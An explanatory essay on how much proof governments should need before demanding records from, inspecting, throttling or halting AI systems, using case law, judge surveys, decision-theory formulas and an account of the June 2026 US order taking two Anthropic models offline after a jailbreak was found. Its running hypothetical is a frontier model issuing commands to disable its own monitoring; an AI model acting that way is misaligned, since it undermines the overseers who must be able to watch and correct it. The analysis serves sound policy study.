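# Standards of proof for government intervention in AI systems, from inspection to a full halt

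## What is a standard of proof, and which AI measures would need one?

A standard of proof is the degree of confidence that a decision-maker must have in a fact before acting on it. Police officers, judges, juries and regulators all work under such standards, which vary widely. An officer needs far less confidence to stop someone in the street than a jury needs to convict them. The question of how confident a government must be also arises when it wants to inspect an AI company, slow down one of its systems or switch the system off.

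Suppose an engineer at an AI developer tells a government official that a frontier model in internal use has twice issued commands that would have disabled the monitoring on its own servers. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators usually define them by the computing power used in training. The official has one witness and no logs, and the company says the engineer misread a routine test. Can the official demand the logs, send inspectors, order the company to cut the model's internet access, or have the model switched off? Delay could allow serious harm if the engineer is right, but a shutdown would needlessly hurt the company and everyone who relies on the model if he is wrong. A lawyer would first ask how sure the official must be before taking each step, and courts already have names for most of these levels of certainty.

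### The standards, from weakest to strongest

Reasonable suspicion is the weakest standard in common use. An officer has it when she can point to specific facts that make wrongdoing or danger a real possibility, which is more than a hunch but less than belief. The standard comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an officer's limited frisk of a man without the stronger grounds that a full search needs. Police still use it routinely to justify brief street stops. In the AI case, an engineer's report that gives dates, server names and the commands he saw would probably meet this standard, while an unsigned message that the model "is dangerous" would not.

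Reasonable grounds to believe something are facts that would lead a careful person to think it is true. The near-equivalent in the United States is probable cause, which police need for an arrest or a search warrant. In the leading case, *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police had an informant's tip and had confirmed parts of it themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court described the magistrate's task as a "practical, common sense decision" about whether there is "a fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place, and it gave significant weight to the confirmed details. An official whose only source is a worried engineer is in much the same position, and her case gets stronger with every detail she can confirm without him.

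The name "probable cause" is misleading, because an officer can have probable cause without a belief that is "more likely true than false". *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (Seltzer, Canan, Cannon and colleagues, 2016) quotes a District of Columbia appeals court that was puzzled by this. Adequate evidence, a standard for urgent orders in US nuclear regulation, requires about as much proof as probable cause.

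Preponderance of the evidence, which British lawyers call the balance of probabilities, means more likely than not. Courts apply it in ordinary civil lawsuits, where one private party wants money from another.

Clear and convincing evidence makes a fact highly probable. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this standard in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), after Frank Addington's mother petitioned a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital. The appeal was about how strongly the state had to prove that he was ill and needed confinement. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough, while Addington wanted the criminal standard. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state needs at least clear and convincing evidence to commit someone indefinitely, and may set a higher standard. US courts also require clear and convincing evidence, or a close variant,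 for deportation, loss of citizenship and the ending of parental rights.

The severity of a measure does not determine the standard of proof by itself, though. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed indefinite commitment of people acquitted by reason of insanity on a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard than *Addington* required for other people. The Court in *Addington* had worried about locking someone up for "idiosyncratic behavior", and in *Jones* it considered that risk smaller or absent after an insanity verdict.

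Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction, and American courts treat it as a constitutional requirement. Judges in the District of Columbia tell juries that a reasonable doubt is one that would make a reasonable person "hesitate to act in the graver or more important matters in life", and that the government does not have to reach mathematical or scientific certainty.

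### What judges say when someone asks for a number

Several researchers have asked judges to turn these phrases into percentages. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reports a mail survey of 1,200 state and federal judges, a third of whom replied. On a ten-point scale, the judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 8.9 on average and preponderance at 6.1. Groups of 69 jurors and 88 students both put preponderance at 7.3, well above "more likely than not".

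For *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) wrote to every federal judge and got 195 completed questionnaires. Seltzer and colleagues put similar questions to 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The standard deviation in the last column shows how far a judge's answer typically was from the average, in percentage points.

| Standard | Federal judges, 1981: average | Mostly state judges, 2007–2012: average | Standard deviation, 2007–2012 |
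|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 |

The averages rise in the same order as the standards do in legal doctrine, and the two surveys agree closely on the highest standard. Individual judges, however, disagree widely. In the later survey, two in five put reasonable suspicion above 50 per cent, which would require more certainty for a street stop than for a verdict in a civil suit. McCauliff's respondents placed probable cause anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, and 21 of 171 said that proof beyond a reasonable doubt means 100 per cent. When Judge Jack Weinstein polled the ten judges of his own New York court in the 1970s, their figures for reasonable doubt ranged from 76 to 95 per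 cent, and one colleague dismissed the clear and convincing evidence standard as "elusive and unhelpful".

These surveys are weak in some ways. The later one used a convenience sample of judges, the federal judges chose whether to answer, and nobody was deciding an actual case. Still, the results matter for AI because judges disagreed most about the low standards, which a legislator would naturally attach to early steps such as a demand for records. Two conscientious officials could read the same engineer's report, apply the words "reasonable suspicion", and reach opposite conclusions.

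There are several objections to writing the numbers into law. The Supreme Court has called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages" because it depends on all the circumstances together. Many judges who wrote to McCauliff similarly said that they weigh the quality of evidence, and that a percentage means different things in different kinds of case. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe worried that jurors who hear "95 per cent" would take it to mean that the law accepts a fixed rate of wrongful convictions, and might become more willing to convict.

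The dispute over quantifying reasonable doubt came up in *In re As.H.* (2004), a robbery case from Washington, D.C. The victim was the only witness, and she rated her certainty about the accused at "seven or eight" out of ten. Two of the three appeal judges reversed the finding of guilt, partly because Simon and Mahan's survey had found that very few judges would convict at 80 per cent. The third called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

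Experiments give the other side some support. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of research on how jurors understand judges' instructions, reports that stricter standards made verdicts for plaintiffs rarer only when the definition included a number, alone or with the legal wording. In *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases*, Solan argues from empirical studies and linguistic analysis that clear and convincing evidence is harder to establish in practice than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which would mean the two strictest standards are ranked in the wrong order.

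The case against numbers looks weaker for a regulator than for a jury, because officials decide many similar cases and can give written reasons. But a glossary alone would not be enough. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves the phrase "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent, yet in a study that Seltzer and colleagues describe, 556 survey respondents took it to mean between 65 and 75 per cent. In that study, people understood best when they saw the phrase and the number together.

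### Standard, burden, trigger and review

Arguments about proof are often confused because people use one term for several ideas. Even judges say "burden of proof" when they mean the standard of proof, and McCauliff's title uses the phrase the same way. For AI measures, it helps to distinguish four ideas.

The standard of proof is how convinced the official must be. The burden of proof is the duty to convince the official, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. The missing logs would count against the government if it bears the burden, but against the developer if the developer has to prove that the model is safe. The outcome would differ even if the standard were a preponderance of the evidence in both cases.

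The trigger is what the government must prove before it may take a measure. In *Addington* the jury had to find both that the man was mentally ill and that he needed hospital care to protect himself or others. The trigger in an AI law might be "the model has disabled its monitoring" or "the model is capable of disabling its monitoring". A regulator could prove the capability in a laboratory long before any incident, so changing the trigger can widen the regulator's powers more than lowering the standard of proof would.

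The standard of review is how closely a court checks an official's decision. *Gates* involves both kinds of standard. The magistrate who issues the warrant asks whether there is a fair probability of finding evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that judges who later review the warrant ask only whether the magistrate "had a substantial basis" for concluding that there was, and do not decide the question afresh.

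In US administrative law the usual standard of review is substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable mind to accept the conclusion. Courts use it to review an agency's decision, but it is easily mistaken for how convinced the agency must be before it acts. When McCauliff asked judges to express substantial evidence as a percentage, they put it at 49 per cent on average, below preponderance, and several reasonably objected that a review standard does not belong on the same scale as a standard of proof. For example, an official might have to be convinced that a danger is more likely than not, and a court might then uphold her order as reasonable even though the judges would have decided differently. A bill that specifies only "substantial evidence" therefore leaves open how sure the official must be.

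### Proving a risk and proving a harm

Most legal triggers concern something that has happened, such as a robbery or a breach of contract. Governments will often want to act on an AI system before anything has happened, and Addington's case shows that a standard of proof can apply there too, even though nobody can prove the future. Addington did not dispute the state's evidence that he had threatened his parents, been violent in hospital and damaged property, but he did dispute that he was "probably dangerous". The jury therefore had to judge a risk, and the U.S. Supreme Court set a standard of proof for that judgment, although the justices doubted that psychiatry could ever establish such a risk beyond a reasonable doubt.

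A finding of this kind contains two probabilities. One belongs to the trigger: how likely the harm is. The other belongs to the standard: how confident the decision-maker is that the harm really is that likely. "It is more likely than not that there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster" is therefore a coherent finding. Write $p$ for the chance of disaster if the system keeps running, and $E$ for the evidence. The trigger is $p \geq 0.05$, and a preponderance standard requires

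$$P(p \geq 0.05 \mid E) > 0.5.$$

In an invented example, inspectors think that a safeguard either works as the developer claims, making the chance of disaster 0.1 per cent, or has a hidden flaw, making it 8 per cent. The evidence makes the flaw 60 per cent likely. The official can then find, on a preponderance, that the risk is at least 5 per cent, since the flaw is more likely than not. She has not found that a disaster is likely. The overall chance, averaged over both possibilities, is about 4.8 per cent.

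If the flaw is instead only 30 per cent likely, but would create a 50 per cent chance of disaster, the overall chance of disaster rises to about 15 per cent. The same test is not met, however, because the official is not more than half sure that the risk exceeds the threshold. A legislator who wants the law to cover this second case has to lower the standard or write the trigger in terms of the overall chance.

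One philosophical objection to applying a standard of proof to a risk estimate is that, if a probability only measures someone's belief, being 60 per cent sure of a 5 per cent chance seems to reduce to a single probability. To keep the two figures separate, the 5 per cent should refer to something about the system that evidence can bear on, such as how often it disables its monitoring over a thousand test runs. This works well for failures that testers can repeat, but less well for a one-off catastrophe. There, the 5 per cent comes from somebody's model of how events would unfold, and the 60 per cent has to reflect any doubts about that model.

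People drafting laws can also go wrong in how they combine the trigger with the standard. Almost any powerful model would meet a test of "reasonable suspicion that a system may pose a risk", because the test requires only a suspicion of a possible risk. A test of "clear and convincing evidence that a system has caused a catastrophe" would prevent an official from acting until after the catastrophe.

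### A complete scale in one institution

The American standards developed in different courts for different purposes. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes, applies a series of standards to a single case. Under Article 53 of the *Rome Statute*, the court's founding treaty, the prosecutor opens an investigation if the information provides "a reasonable basis to believe" that a crime within the court's jurisdiction has occurred or is under way. De Meester (2016) notes in *Article 53*, a commentary on that provision, that the same threshold applies when the prosecutor starts an investigation on her own initiative. The judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" to issue an arrest warrant or a summons, "substantial grounds to believe" to confirm the charges, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

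The prosecutor uses the early powers to collect the evidence that the later ones require. The low first threshold burdens the suspect relatively little, and without it the prosecutor would have trouble gathering enough evidence to meet the higher ones. An AI regulator could work the same way. It could use the engineer's account to justify a demand for logs, use the logs to justify an inspection, and use the inspection to determine whether there is a case for a halt.

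Under Article 53, the prosecutor "shall" investigate unless she finds no reasonable basis to do so, whereas a legislator could leave an AI regulator free to do nothing. Even when the threshold is met, the prosecutor also considers whether the case is admissible, how grave the crime is and what the victims' interests are. The treaty is less help with forecasts, because it is concerned with past or present crimes.

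The court's experience also shows how small differences in wording cause trouble. According to the abstract of *The 'reasonable basis to proceed' threshold*, a journal article on the court's decisions about Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, the case law had indicated three broad thresholds until a panel of judges authorised an investigation in Kenya and held that "reasonable basis" was a fourth, lower than the rest. A reader comparing "reasonable basis" with "reasonable grounds" could hardly have guessed which was lower. McCauliff had warned in 1982 that new phrases multiply and end up in the same place on the scale. An AI statute would do better with a few standards that courts already know.

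### The AI measures, in order of severity

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) catalogues the tools that a government might use. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and advocate building the capacity for a coordinated halt. They group the tools by technical function, such as tracking chips, monitoring computing power or protecting model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). Ranking the measures by how much they take from the developer and its users is more useful for questions of proof.

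Governments can use some of the tools without proving anything about a particular company. For example, a rule that every frontier developer must report its models' capabilities applies regardless of how careful each developer is. A standard of proof becomes relevant when an official singles out one developer or system. The official can then take five kinds of action.

1. She can demand records: logs, test results, internal incident reports. The model keeps running and the public notices nothing.

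2. She can order an inspection, in which officials or outside evaluators enter a datacentre, examine the company's security or test the model themselves. This exposes trade secrets and takes up staff time, but customers keep their service. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to datacentre inspections or government evaluations.

3. She can throttle or restrict the system, which means slowing it or cutting its users, computing power or functions without switching it off. One version is structured access, where only a limited set of users can reach a dangerous model. The range here is wide. An order that removes one risky function is a mild step, while an order that leaves ten permitted users is close to a halt.

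4. She can impose a temporary halt, which stops the deployment, internal use or training of the system for a limited time. Shutting down a system is fairly straightforward, Barnett and colleagues think, as long as it remains inside datacentres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could do it.

5. She can impose a lasting halt, with no end date or one so remote that the developer must treat the system as lost. For the global halt that they have in mind, Barnett and colleagues want the design to allow for reversal once safety is assured, which means that someone would later have to show that the danger had passed.

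## Why should a harsher measure need stronger proof?

Most people would expect an official to need more proof to switch off a model than to ask for its logs. The seriousness of a shutdown, which is the usual reason given, cannot by itself settle how much proof to demand, because leaving a dangerous model running is serious too. The Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof* (2012). Lawyers often justify the high standard there by the high stakes for the defendant, yet high stakes also make it worse to acquit someone guilty. The standard should depend on how the harm from one mistake compares with the harm from the other, and that comparison stays the same if both harms grow in proportion.

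### Weighing two mistakes

Let $p$ be the probability that a system is dangerous, given everything the official knows. Let $L$ be the loss that a measure averts if the system is dangerous, and $C$ the cost of the measure if it is not. An official who does nothing risks an expected loss of $pL$. An official who acts risks an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Acting is the better choice when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

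If a needless measure would do 100 units of harm and a needed one would prevent 900, the official should act once $p$, the probability that the measure is needed, passes 10 per cent.

$L$ is a net figure. The measure does some harm even when the system is dangerous, and the official subtracts this from the harm averted. $L$ also accounts for the chance that the danger never turns into harm. For example, a hidden flaw with an 8 per cent chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 12,500 has an expected loss of 1,000. So $p$ is only the official's confidence that the flaw exists.

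Kaplow points out that doctors already reason this way. A doctor wants to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer, not just to think it more likely than not, before prescribing chemotherapy, which is risky and expensive. But the same doctor might recommend a vitamin to someone with only a small chance of benefiting. Kaplow thinks this reasoning also suits legal decisions about future conduct, such as licences, drug approvals and injunctions. For example, a licensing examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary motorist.

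The formula also shows how much worse a needless halt must be than a failure to halt a dangerous system to justify a given standard. A preponderance standard makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad. Judges put clear and convincing evidence at about 75 per cent, which makes sense if a needless halt is three times as bad. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, at 90 per cent, makes sense if a needless halt is nine times as bad. A legislator who picks a standard for AI halts implicitly chooses one of these ratios.

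The legal scholar John Kaplan applied decision theory to verdicts in 1968. *Session 13*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on his article, mentions the alternative view that a juror's job is to find the truth, not to maximise anything. That view has some appeal in a criminal trial, but it helps an AI regulator less, because she has to decide whether a model runs tomorrow and may not know the truth by then.

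### Throttling compared with a halt

An official can usually choose among several measures. In this invented example, where only the proportions matter, a dangerous system would cause a loss of 1,000 if nobody intervened. Throttling the system would cause a loss of 10 but avert 70 per cent of that 1,000. Halting it would cause a loss of 100 but avert 95 per cent.

Throttling beats doing nothing when $p$ exceeds $10/(10+700)$, or 1.4 per cent. The halt should be compared with throttling, because that is what the official would otherwise do. The halt imposes an extra loss of 90 and averts an extra 250, so it is worth ordering only when $p$ exceeds $90/(90+250)$, or 26.5 per cent. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, with the best one in bold.

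| Probability that the system is dangerous | Do nothing | Throttle | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **10** | 12.9 | 99.5 |
| 5% | 50 | **24.5** | 97.5 |
| 15% | 150 | **53.5** | 92.5 |
| 40% | 400 | 126 | **80** |

At 15 per cent, a halt is clearly better than doing nothing, but throttling is better still. An official who considered only those first two options would start ordering halts at 9.5 per cent, which is far too early. A halt needs stronger proof than throttling here because throttling already removes most of the danger with little disruption, and a halt causes much more disruption for each further unit of danger it removes.

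The order of the steps therefore depends on how well the milder measure works. If throttling averted only 5 per cent of the loss, perhaps because the developer could not separate the dangerous function from the rest of the model, it would not be worthwhile until $p$ reached 16.7 per cent. A halt would be worthwhile from 9.5 per cent, so the official should skip throttling.

The size of the feared loss matters even more. If it rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and nothing else changes, throttling becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 0.14 per cent and a halt at about 3.5 per cent. The halt still needs more proof than throttling, but both need far less than they did at 1,000.

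All these figures are low by legal standards. Judges in the two surveys put reasonable suspicion at 30 to 42 per cent, which is above even the 26.5 per cent for a halt. To justify requiring clear and convincing evidence for a halt, a legislator would have to believe that the extra cost of halting rather than throttling, when a halt is not needed, is three times the extra loss a halt would avert when it is needed. The example treats 700 and 950 as net savings. If they are gross savings, and the cost of each measure must still be subtracted, the figure for a halt rises from 26.5 to 36 per cent.

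### Judge Posner's formula

American judges face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party until trial. They must decide before they have heard all the evidence, and a wrong decision either way can do damage that money will not repair.

The best-known formula for this choice comes from Judge Richard Posner's opinion in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986). Hospital Products, a small and financially troubled firm, made surgical stapling systems. It told dealers that American Hospital Supply, a huge distributor, no longer had the right to sell them. The distributor sued for breach of contract and obtained an injunction that kept the contract alive until trial. A federal appeals court in Chicago upheld it, and Posner wrote that a judge should choose the course that minimises "the costs of being mistaken".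 The judge should grant the injunction only if

$$P \times H_p > (1-P) \times H_d,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, $H_p$ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and $H_d$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge agrees. Rearranged, the test is $P > H_d/(H_p+H_d)$, the same threshold as before with different letters. If the two harms are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than 50 per cent chance of winning.

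Posner also counted harm to people outside the lawsuit. Hospital Products argued that the injunction would reduce competition and so hurt the hospitals that bought staplers. The court was not persuaded on the facts, but Posner accepted that any such harm should be included in $H_d$. In an AI case, the customers who would lose a model are in the same position as the hospitals.

Posner's $P$, the chance that the plaintiff is legally in the right, is different from $p$, the chance that the AI system is dangerous. A regulator could be nearly certain that a developer broke a reporting rule and still think its model is probably harmless. She should not use the probability of a violation to justify a halt.

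Judge Swygert dissented, complaining that the majority never put a number on any variable in its formula. He thought nobody could. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, an article on the formula, calls Posner's project "an abomination in theory and practice". In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe had already argued that mathematical methods would conflict with other important values even if they made verdicts more accurate.

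Posner had conceded part of this when he presented the formula as a summary of the factors that courts already weighed and said that judges usually cannot quantify them. That seems a fair defence, because an official who cannot give exact values for $C$ and $L$ can often still say which is larger and roughly by how much. But if she guesses badly, the formula does not correct the error.

Courts in Chicago still apply a verbal version of this idea. In *Milwaukee Electric Tool Corporation v. The Individuals* (2025), a trademark case about power-tool batteries, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described a sliding scale: the less likely a plaintiff is to win, the more the balance of harms must favour it. Unlike Posner's formula, this scale requires a minimum likelihood of success. A "mere possibility" is not enough, however great the harm.

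The U.S. Supreme Court set another limit in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about the Navy's sonar training. Lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case could get an injunction on a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Court called that too lenient and required such harm to be likely. According to Lynch's *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, a minority of federal appeals courts have since abandoned the sliding scale. On a strict reading of *Winter*, a 5 per cent chance of an enormous disaster would not justify an injunction, although the formula might easily favour one. A legislature could write a different rule for an AI regulator's own orders, but judges used to *Winter* may not like it.

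### When the feared harm is a catastrophe

Some people fear that advanced AI could kill much or all of humanity. If $L$ is that large, almost any evidence seems to justify a halt. If the loss in the invented example is one million, a halt is better than throttling once $p$ exceeds 0.036 per cent, or about one in 2,800. Even an unsigned warning, which falls short of reasonable suspicion, might well persuade an official that $p$ is higher than that, and a standard of proof that such a warning can meet does not restrain anybody.

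*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments should set conservative limits and stop development, possibly for decades, before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. This reasoning supports a general rule that binds every developer, but it does not justify letting an official halt one company's model on thin evidence while its rivals carry on.

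There are at least four replies to the argument from catastrophe, and they are not equally good.

Estimates of catastrophic loss are speculative. *Dark Speculation* (2025), by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, contrasts AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and can count cases. With frontier AI, analysts cannot list the events to which they would assign probabilities. A regulator who badly overestimates the probability or severity of a disaster may prohibit or delay a technology without good reason. In the paper's model, this error is more likely early on, when analysts have worked through few scenarios.

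Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers detailed scenarios, such as a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write similarly detailed AI scenarios and a separate group of underwriters to judge their likelihood and cost. The underwriters could then give a frightening scenario a very low probability. The idea is sensible but untested on AI, and separating the groups would not help if the underwriters were as anxious as the writers.

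The reply can also support the opposite conclusion, because a speculative loss may turn out larger than the estimate. Carpenter and colleagues worry at least as much about analysts who look only at past disasters and miss those nobody has imagined. But nobody can tell a probability of one in 2,800 from one in 28,000 on an engineer's word, so the formula isn't a useful guide at that level.

Repeated false alarms could also weaken later orders. An official who halted systems whenever $p$ was exactly 3.5 per cent would order about 28 needless halts for every needed one. The formula allows for this by counting 100 for each needless halt, but that figure leaves out the effect on later orders. After a dozen false alarms, developers might comply slowly and judges might stop believing the regulator. That damage belongs in $C$. If it added 50 per false alarm, the threshold for a halt would rise from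 3.5 to 5.3 per cent. The 50 is a guess, and the effect could be much larger if one faulty test kept triggering halts at different companies. Still, it would have to be enormous to bring the threshold anywhere near an ordinary legal standard.

The harm to people who depend on the system is more tangible. A hospital may use the model to read scans, or an emergency service may use it to route calls. If counting these users raises $C$ for a halt from 100 to 1,000, and the feared loss $L$ is 10,000, a halt beats throttling only above a probability of 28 per cent. That is close to the original figure, although the feared loss is ten times as large. In an extreme case, a halt could cause deaths or move the developer's customers to a less careful rival. An official who includes unlikely disasters in $L$ has to include them in $C$ as well.

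Political abuse is the hardest of the four to put into the formula, because the formula assumes that the official is honest. Kaplow argues that a high standard of proof is especially valuable when a government might use the law against its opponents, since it can concentrate its resources on one target and may even fabricate evidence. He adds that civil proceedings against companies can serve an overzealous official almost as well as criminal ones. An official who wanted to punish an AI company for criticising the government could use the argument from catastrophe without inventing an incident. If he asserted that the potential loss was vast, almost any evidence would be enough to justify intervention.

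If the regulator must meet a high standard in every case, it will miss some real dangers. Kaplow admits that nobody can reliably identify the politically motivated cases in advance and apply a tough standard only to those. A partial answer is for legislators to weigh these risks once, when they write the law, and fix a standard for each measure. Officials would then apply that standard and could not lower it by claiming that a particular harm would be worse than any other.

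### What the standard does before any case arises

The discussion so far has treated the developer's behaviour as fixed. Kaplow's main argument is that a standard of proof also changes what people do long before they meet an official. When the law punishes past conduct, a lower standard makes punishment more likely for people who do harm, which deters some of them. It also makes punishment more likely for innocent people who might look guilty, and some of them will give up useful activities, an effect Kaplow calls chilling.

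Both effects could appear at an AI company. A low standard of proof for penalties might persuade one manager to run an expensive containment test that she is tempted to skip. Another manager wants to find out whether a model would disable its own monitoring, so he prompts it to try in a sealed environment. The experiment is useful, but its logs would look alarming to an outsider. If an official can act on weak evidence, the manager may decide not to run the experiment, or to keep poor records of it. In the engineer's case, the company said that the engineer had misread this sort of routine test.

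Kaplow argues that the best standard of proof depends on how many harmful and harmless acts it would discourage and how much harm or benefit each would bring. These factors have little to do with whether the person before the court is more likely than not to be guilty. Strong evidence should be necessary when a lower standard would discourage a lot of useful activity and deter little harm. Weak evidence should be enough when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and little useful activity is at risk.

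One surprising result is that a higher standard of proof can increase the number of innocent people whom courts wrongly find liable. The higher standard weakens deterrence, so people do more harm, investigators open more cases, and more innocent people come under investigation. A legislator who wants to protect careful AI developers therefore cannot assume that the strictest standard is best for them.

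A halt stops a system that may cause harm, and the prospect of one also influences what developers do beforehand. Kaplow gives the example of taking away a driving licence for drunk driving, which keeps the driver off the road and warns others. In such cases, he would weigh the combined benefits of deterrence and prevention against the combined losses from chilling legitimate activity and prohibiting it needlessly.

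He does not claim that anyone can do this precisely. The necessary evidence is hard to get in any field, and for frontier AI it hardly exists. But a legislator can reduce the problem by separating punishment from prevention. Fines could punish a developer for hiding an incident or skipping a test, while halts would depend on the danger ahead. A developer who could be fined for poor records would then have a reason to keep good ones, even if those records might someday support a halt.

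### Reversibility and duration

$C$ and $L$ are not fixed properties of a measure. Both depend on how long it lasts and on whether anyone can undo it.

In the invented example, if the system is safe, a halt for its full term causes 90 more in losses than throttling. Suppose the official instead orders a ten-day halt, during which inspectors will find out whether the flaw exists. If they find nothing, she lifts the order and the extra loss is only 10. If they find the flaw, the halt continues and still averts 250 more in losses than throttling would. The ten-day order is worthwhile if the probability of a flaw is above $10/(10+250)$, or 3.8 per cent, compared with 26.5 per cent for a halt that won't be reviewed. The official can act on much weaker evidence because she will soon have better evidence and can correct a mistake.

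*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous statistical monitoring of AI systems, uses similar reasoning at a much smaller scale. In one example, a monitor estimates the probability that a system is drawing on unreliable data. If the estimate passes a first threshold, the monitor cuts off the doubtful source. If it passes 90 per cent, the monitor also requires two approved sources to agree before the system may give a confident answer. The estimate is 97.7 per cent, so the stricter rule applies, even though nobody has yet checked whether the system's original answer was wrong. *CENTRY* justifies this partly because an operator can easily reverse the change. But the 90 per cent figure is an assumption, and it seems high for such a mild step.

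A temporary order can do permanent damage. According to Judge Swygert's dissent, Hospital Products dismissed its employees after a judge temporarily barred it from selling its staplers directly in the United States. A receiver took over within a week of that order, and the company later filed for bankruptcy. The majority doubted that the later injunction had caused the bankruptcy, but Swygert thought it might have helped destroy the business. If a ten-day halt would ruin a small AI developer, most of the harm would occur in those ten days, so the official should demand nearly as much proof as for a long halt.

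Money can undo only some of this harm. The distributor in that case had to post a $5 million bond to cover harm from a wrongful injunction. A government could similarly promise to compensate developers it halts by mistake, which would reduce the chilling effect. But taxpayers would then bear the loss, and the payment would not help a patient who missed a diagnosis during the halt.

A longer halt needs stronger proof only if its costs grow faster than its benefits. If a halt costs 1 a day and averts an expected loss of 3 a day, the threshold is 25 per cent whether the halt lasts a week or a year. The threshold rises if, for example, customers who would wait a week sign with a rival after three months, or the developer repairs the flaw and further days of the halt avert nothing. Posner noted that the balance of harms may change if an injunction stays in force for years. Chicago's federal courts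 make the same comparison when a party asks them to lift an injunction, weighing the expected harm of ending it against the expected harm of keeping it.

The kind of risk matters as well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. If a deployed model could cause a disaster on any given day, each day of a halt averts some risk. If the danger comes from training the next, more capable model, a month's pause may only postpone it by a month. The pause then reduces the risk only if safety researchers achieve something in that month, and the paper treats their productivity as unknown. An official who wants to halt training would therefore have to explain what the pause is meant to achieve.

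Doing nothing can also be irreversible. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI later, even if they see no need to use it now. Once a dangerous model is widely available, a government would have to control the hardware that can run it, which is much harder than restricting training. $L$ should therefore include the loss of that option.

The amount of proof needed to intervene against a model can therefore change over time. Before release, nobody depends on the model and a delay preserves the government's options, so $C$ is low and $L$ is high. A year after release, hospitals and companies may rely on it, which raises $C$. If copies of its weights are also circulating freely, an order against the developer would avert little harm, and the official would need much stronger evidence to justify one.

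## What happened when the US stopped two AI models without a published standard?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI developer Anthropic to take two models offline three days after their release. The department relied on an export-control power that has no stated standard of proof, and it did not publish its evidence.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

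Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The government learned of it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to senior officials in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model.

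Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company needed a licence "until further notice" before it could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, which turned a restriction on foreign users into a halt.

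Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 went back to roughly 100 vetted US institutions.

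The shutdown hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, lost access to Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model, Maldonado writes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Cybersecurity defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, PYMNTS reports in *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

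Nobody in these accounts gives a figure for the damage. Legion's complaint, as summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), calls the model "integral to building and operating its platform", but Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. The greater damage may be to trust. Maldonado expects buyers to split their work among several suppliers, and foreign customers to consider more seriously Chinese models that Washington cannot switch off.

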